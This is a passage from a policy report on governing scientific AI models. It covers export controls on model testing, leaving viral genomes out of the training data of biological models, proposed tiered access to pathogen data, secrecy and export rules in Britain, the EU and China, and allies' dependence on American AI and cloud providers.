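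Bloomfield and colleagues want the Commerce and State Departments to publish guidance on these tests and promise quick decisions on license requests. The guidance would also confirm that an American who tests a model in good faith is not illegally assisting a weapons program. They also propose narrow exceptions to let approved organizations work with experts from low-risk countries without a separate license each time. The organizations would have to screen staff, keep records and accept audits.

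The guidance seems the better first step, because both departments can already issue multiyear authorizations for named people, and a company could get one before testing begins. The proposed exceptions would be more useful to small testing groups that can't plan that far ahead, but they would need real audits, since a company might otherwise describe ordinary product development as safety testing.

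The underlying rules are also worth keeping. Developers may be liable if a public chatbot gives foreign users controlled answers, so they have an incentive to find those answers before release. Exempting the test but not the release would preserve that incentive.

National laboratories could help with such tests, as NNSA did with Anthropic's nuclear work. But NNSA already knew which nuclear answers were dangerous. Benjamin Trump and colleagues observe that the relevant expertise in biology is spread across universities, hospitals, public-health laboratories and DNA suppliers. A joint biological test would therefore need more outsiders, some of them foreign, and be more likely to run into the export problem.

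### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers have tried to keep a model from gaining a dangerous ability by excluding the relevant data from training. The best-documented example is Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, and its partners. The team trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Because anyone can download the weights and run the model elsewhere, the team could not rely on a filter on its own servers.

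Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that excluding certain viruses from the training data left the model poor at predicting the next letter in their genomes. Its mutation scores for proteins from viruses that infect humans also had no correlation with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked, although it was competitive with leading models on human and bacterial proteins. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

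The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data. This noticeably reduced its performance on virus tests, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

This is good evidence that training data shape what a biological model can do. It is less clear how much of Evo 2's weakness comes from the missing data, because viruses may be harder to model than other organisms. Training a second version with the viruses included would settle that, but it would have meant building the model the team was trying to avoid. Leaving out the viruses also makes the model less useful for medicine and agriculture, including work on vaccines and viral diseases of crops. The removal isn't a lasting safeguard either, because further training can restore some of the missing ability.

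Control over data still looks more promising in biology than control over computing power. Training the largest version of Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/44 of the limit in the Commerce Department's repealed control on model weights. *ViroBench* (Ouyang and Dong, 2026) also found that the variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than model size on virus tasks.

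OpenAI has chosen to restrict users through its Rosalind Biodefense program, which offers advanced biological capabilities to approved developers and government partners working on public health and pandemic preparedness. This keeps the model useful for vaccine research but requires someone to decide whom to trust. Benjamin Trump and colleagues worry that large institutions with government connections will get access first, and argue for including diagnostic laboratories, DNA-screening teams and scientists in regions likely to suffer outbreaks. They also think the 30-day period in the federal government's voluntary system for early access to new models is too short for biology, where assessing a risk may take months.

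### Five levels of pathogen data

A model builder's decision to leave data out has little effect if other people can download the same data and add them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose restricting some new data before they become public. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels depend on what an AI model could reasonably be expected to learn from the data:

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
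|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Certain traits of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove who they are |
| 3 | Traits that affect how dangerous viruses are, in families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, with work in a secure enclave |
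| 4 | What makes variants more dangerous than natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening of users, with work in a secure enclave |

The strictest controls apply only at the top, but some restrictions begin at level 1. In *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with a co-author of the proposal, the host says an estimated 1% of biological data would be restricted. That small share could include most of the data a virologist uses every day.

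Data that are already public would stay public. The lead scientist would choose a level for new data before collecting them, and a committee would review the choice by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Congress would set up an expert board to write the detailed rules, which would also cover privately funded work.

The thresholds need more work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize older dual-use policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, but use the same phrase in their own definitions of levels 1 to 4. They expect the board to replace it with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. They also assume that measurements linking a virus's genes to its behavior are especially important for dangerous abilities in models. Some models already predict such behavior from sequences alone, and they accept that the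 levels would need revision if large models can learn enough from simpler data.

Supporters can point to wide agreement that some control is necessary. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for governing certain biological data like sensitive health records. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, however, the researchers endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, which is weaker support for these five levels specifically.

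The case for open data is strongest during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely sympathetic blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the proposal to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, and vaccine developers were using early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research on how the virus entered cells might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to decide to do so before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

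An exception that starts automatically when health authorities report a new human disease, and is reviewed afterwards, would avoid most of this delay. It would also open the data while some of the most sensitive research was under way, so the board would have to decide in advance which kinds of data the exception covered.

Access committees may also be slow. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves report that requests for human genetic data from the National Institutes of Health can take months, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that are hard to appeal. Secure enclaves with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive, and the proposal relies on Congress to fund them. Other countries with major biological laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, since a U.S. restriction achieves little if a laboratory elsewhere publishes equivalent data.

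*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, to instead grade access to biological AI tools by risk. This would leave the data open to virologists but couldn't control models people have already downloaded. The two approaches work better together, with restrictions on a few new datasets and on the most capable closed models.

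### Using the Genesis Mission to update the rules

In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) see the Genesis Mission as an opportunity to modernize oversight of dual-use research. They argue in general terms, without drafting a rule, that faster research makes clear rules more urgent and that the mission is a natural place for the government to develop them.

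When Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote, the government had not finished replacing its dual-use policy. The July 2026 policy has since replaced it for federally funded experiments. It doesn't resolve the harder question they raised of how to oversee a private scientist who takes a federal model or dataset and does the laboratory work independently.

The Energy Department could deal with part of this by contract. The mission's standard data-use and model-sharing agreements could require every user to follow the July policy, whoever pays for the experiments. The department could also add a biosecurity level to each dataset's data card. Neither step would need a new law, but they would not bind someone who downloads an open-weight model without signing an agreement.

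## Rules in Britain, the European Union and China

American rules have little effect on a scientist who trains a similar model on local data in Oxford, Munich or Shanghai. Britain, the European Union and China have their own controls on secrets, exports and foreign researchers. None of them appears to require a license for AI model weights as such, so how they treat a model depends mostly on what it contains and how the recipient intends to use it.

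| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| How research data become secret | Whoever creates information for the government chooses its tier | Member states classify under their own laws; EU bodies grade only the information they handle | Designated officials classify under the state secrets law |
| What an AI model needs before export | A license if it contains listed technology or the exporter suspects a weapons use | Much the same, with licenses from national authorities | A license if it falls under a listed technology, which includes some algorithms |
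| Vetting of foreign researchers | By nationality and subject, before the visa | By member states; EU programs can exclude organizations | Special rules for access to secrets, with tighter limits on China's own scientists |
| What stays open | Published work and basic scientific research | The same | Publicly funded data by default, with broad exceptions; open-weight models in practice |

### Britain

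Britain's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (Cabinet Office, 2024) divides government information into OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The person who creates a document, called the "information creator", usually chooses its tier by judging how much harm a leak would do and who is likely to want the information. Colleagues may challenge the choice, but only the creator can change it. The policy is not a statute, so prosecutors rely on the Official Secrets Act 1989. Most offenses under the Act require a damaging disclosure, so a marking alone seldom determines whether a leak is a crime.

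An AI team can get a quick answer this way, but its quality depends on the creator's foresight. The policy warns that a collection of OFFICIAL data may need extra controls, but it does not require a higher tier. A British laboratory with a table of 1,000 weapon seals could therefore restrict access to the table and leave it at OFFICIAL, unless somebody noticed that the pattern in the data warranted a SECRET classification. The policy defines the creator as the person with authority over making or distributing the information, which is hard to apply to a model trained on reports from 20 teams.

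In Britain, section 80 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 lets ministers prohibit the disclosure of information about uranium enrichment, whether or not it is classified. This comes close to treating the information as secret from birth, though Britain has no such general rule for nuclear information.

Under British export law, the nationality of colleagues in the same building does not matter. The country has no "deemed exports", according to the government's guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*. The visa holder from India in the earlier example could help train the reactor model in Oxford without an export license, but emailing the weights to Mumbai could require one. However, HM Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that the controls also cover transfers inside Britain if the software or technology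 is for weapons of mass destruction.

The British exemption for research is narrower than the American one. American rules depend largely on whether the scientists intend to publish, while British rules depend on the purpose of the work. Under British guidance, basic scientific research must be intended solely to add to human knowledge, without a short-term practical aim or a specific technical problem to solve. A model of how turbulence forms might qualify, but a model for cooling jet engine blades would not, even if the team planned to publish everything.

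The guidance also treats controlled research as non-public until it is published, so until then a team needs a license to send it to a foreign journal's reviewers. A physicist therefore seems to take less legal risk by posting a paper publicly than by sending it to one referee in Boston, which surely wasn't intended.

The British Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) announced new dual-use list entries for quantum computers, advanced chips and computers that contain them, but none specifically for AI models. In 2025, officials made 15,010 decisions on standard export licenses for all kinds of goods. They refused 501 applications and told 2,865 applicants, nearly a fifth, that they needed no license, which suggests that many exporters can't tell whether they need one or prefer to check. The median case on the new licensing system took 19 working days. That wait is tolerable for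 a machine tool, but a team that retrains its model every week would want a license that covers later versions.

Nationality matters when a researcher applies for a British visa. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreign researchers to get a certificate first. The *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* covers AI, computer science and physics, but also zoology and astronomy. Citizens of 38 countries are exempt, including Canada, the United States, Japan and every EU member. A Canadian born in Shanghai would therefore need no certificate, although the US Energy Department treats such a person as Chinese.

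The scheme has some odd gaps for AI. It covers jobs only at employers that also have a license to sponsor students, so a Chinese machine-learning researcher may need a certificate to join a university but not to join an AI company. It covers research degrees in AI but not taught master's degrees. Students must also apply again within 28 days if their research proposal changes, which could happen often in such a fast-moving field.

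Access to Britain's national AI computers depends mainly on where the work happens. The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page requires projects on its two machines to take place in Britain and aim to benefit it. The *AI open access call* (2026) invited researchers and companies based in Britain to request up to 1.4 million processor hours each on Isambard-AI in Bristol. The call set no nationality test, whereas an American laboratory has to approve each foreign user.

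Applicants to Isambard-AI answer questions on "trusted research", the British term for research security. The assessors, who are also applicants, don't score those answers, so any real check must come from the officials who also see the forms. In *Trusted research and innovation*, UKRI promises closer checks on work it funds in 17 sensitive areas of the economy. The government can also pause a project's computer access for urgent national needs.

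### The European Union

Regulation 2021/821 sets a common EU list of dual-use items, and national authorities issue the licenses. Most listed items move freely between member states, so a laboratory in Munich can usually send unpublished weights to one in Paris without a license. Sending them outside the EU or making them available for download there is an export. A general authorization covers many exports to close partners, including Britain, Japan and the United States, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*.

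The regulation exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as work "principally" to learn about fundamental principles and not "primarily" aimed at a practical goal. This is a little more generous than the "solely" in the British guidance, but the exemption still depends on the purpose of the work. A model that predicts the properties of materials is hard to classify, because its developers usually want both to improve theory and to make better products, such as batteries.

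The exemption for basic research applies to controlled "technology". A separate note on software exempts publicly available programs but has no equivalent exemption for basic research. The regulation doesn't specify whether a model's weights are technology or software. If they are software, an unpublished model from a basic physics project could need a license even when the unpublished paper describing it does not.

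The EU has no general deemed export rule either. But a scientist may need authorization to give a visitor from outside the EU technical help with a listed item if the authorities have warned that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state, so the EU cannot decide what is secret in Germany or France. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also allows a state to withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Under the Euratom Treaty, member states each propose a secrecy grade for sensitive results from the European nuclear research program, and the strictest one applies, so a single government can restrict a result for all of them. A European model trained on nuclear data from several countries would probably face the same problem,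 whether or not the treaty applied, because each country could insist on its own grade.

EU research programs exclude organizations more readily than people. Article 22(5) of the regulation for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, allows calls for proposals to exclude organizations based outside the EU, and sometimes companies inside it that are controlled from outside. Since 2023, the program's rules have also barred organizations established in China from "innovation actions", the projects closest to the market. But a Chinese postdoctoral researcher employed at a university in Munich works for a German institution, so Germany and the university decide on any vetting. In 2024, the Council of the EU called for stronger research security in a nonbinding recommendation.

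### China

China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets took effect on May 1, 2024. Designated officials assign information, including scientific information, to one of three levels, and the secrecy authorities settle doubtful cases. This system is broadly similar to the American one. The revision also addresses compilation by requiring organizations to protect data that become a state secret when combined or linked, and requiring the authorities to guard against the resulting leaks. Large training sets are an obvious candidate for this protection. The law also covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. They resemble America's controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the limits of the category are just as hard for outsiders to determine.

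China's 2018 rules make openness the norm for publicly funded scientific data. The exceptions include state secrets, national security, trade secrets, privacy and the public interest, and the public-interest exception could cover almost anything. Scientists who have to give data to a foreign journal must first deposit the data with their own institution, which gives the institution a chance to object.

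In 2020, China added some algorithms to its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. One entry covers systems that recommend content to users by analyzing their data. Another covers interactive AI interfaces, including speech recognition and techniques for understanding the user, and officials could stretch it to cover chatbots. A revision in July 2025 added battery technology to the catalogue.

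To export a restricted technology, a company must get preliminary approval before serious negotiations and a license after it signs the contract. This procedure suits a sale, but a company that posts its weights for anyone to download has no buyer and no contract, so it is unclear when the company would apply for either.

Chinese companies still release leading open-weight models. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn in *Sovereign by necessity* that Beijing might restrict future models, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

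For now, China's limits on people look tighter than its limits on models. Under the secrets law, staff with access to secrets need approval to travel abroad, and restrictions continue for a period after they leave the job. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, had handed in their passports. Both reports describe informal instructions, which researchers can't look up or appeal as they could a published rule.

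The Export Control Law of 2020 might also restrict researchers inside China. It covers Chinese citizens and organizations that supply controlled items to foreigners, and its wording could allow something like the American deemed export rule. Meanwhile, China is recruiting young foreign scientists, and since October 2025 it has offered them a visa that doesn't require an invitation from an employer.

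### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items to control. It dates from 1996 and succeeded COCOM, which coordinated Western restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc. It is not a treaty, so an entry has legal force only after a member puts it into national law. The lists still appear to have no entry for AI models. Members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them, so a single objection can block a proposal. There is also no obvious proposal to make, since the United States tried a limit based on computing power and then repealed it. For some other technologies, governments have adopted controls without waiting for consensus. *NTE 2024/04* (2024) describes British controls on quantum and semiconductor technology that "like-minded countries" also promised to adopt. Even a common entry for models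 would leave out China, which is not a member, and software in the public domain, which the lists exempt.

### Allies that depend on American models

Without common rules, an ally's access to the best closed models depends on decisions in Washington. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic cut off British users along with everybody else. Two months later, Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argued that access to leading models is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that the developer's home country can withdraw it within days.

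They don't think most countries can solve this by training their own models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced models. Isambard-AI draws roughly 5 megawatts, while a single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They advise allies to use at least two suppliers, store the weights of an open model, and own enough computers to run it. They also want governments to negotiate guarantees of continued access.

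The advice on stored weights is sound, and a laboratory could follow it without waiting for its government. But it would have to pay for computing hardware as well as storage, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. The substitute may also be worse at the task the laboratory needs it for. In a joint British and American test on 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models succeeded about 20 times. According to reports in July, the US government was also considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which could put an ally's main supplier and its fallback under the same government's influence.

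The case for negotiated guarantees is less convincing, partly because of Woodward and Rogoyski's own example. Europe built the Galileo satellite system despite decades of alliance with the United States because it did not fully trust America to keep GPS available. A promise about AI models would be no easier to believe. Woodward and Rogoyski also acknowledge generalizing from one episode, and Fable was back within three weeks.

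### NATO and Amazon's cloud

Stored model weights are of little use if an American company owns the computers that run them and cuts off access. The Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, examined defense systems in 28 European countries and rated 23 as being at medium to high risk from an American shutdown, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech 'kill switch' risks undermining majority of EU defence systems*. It considered only Austria fully independent. The dependence is real, but the institute's risk ratings deserve some caution because it also presents military cloud computing as an opportunity for European companies.

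NATO has nevertheless moved further toward American cloud providers. In September 2026, it approved Amazon Web Services (AWS) for information marked NATO Restricted. This is the lowest of the alliance's four classified grades, according to Wprost's *NATO zatwierdziło chmurę Amazona*, and each country must still accredit its own systems. AWS documented its compliance with D32, a NATO technical directive, and Spain's national cryptology center assessed that compliance for the whole alliance. ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval* reports that members can use any of 15 AWS regions in NATO countries, only seven of which are in mainland Europe.

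Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications agency, put about 80% of administrative and operational work at the lowest grade, according to Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování*. NATO policy still keeps Secret information out of commercial clouds, and the alliance runs smaller AI models on local machines for intelligence and logistics.

America's nuclear weapons agency, by contrast, already has an Amazon cloud for Secret Restricted Data. The difference is reasonable, since Washington does not have to worry that a foreign government will order Amazon to cut it off. Tucker (2026), in *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*, treats NATO's approval of Amazon's cloud as a sign of Europe's dependence. D32 sets requirements for protecting information in a public cloud, but Washington could still order a service that meets them to shut down. An ally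 that moves its work to such a service should keep a usable copy of its data and models on machines it owns.
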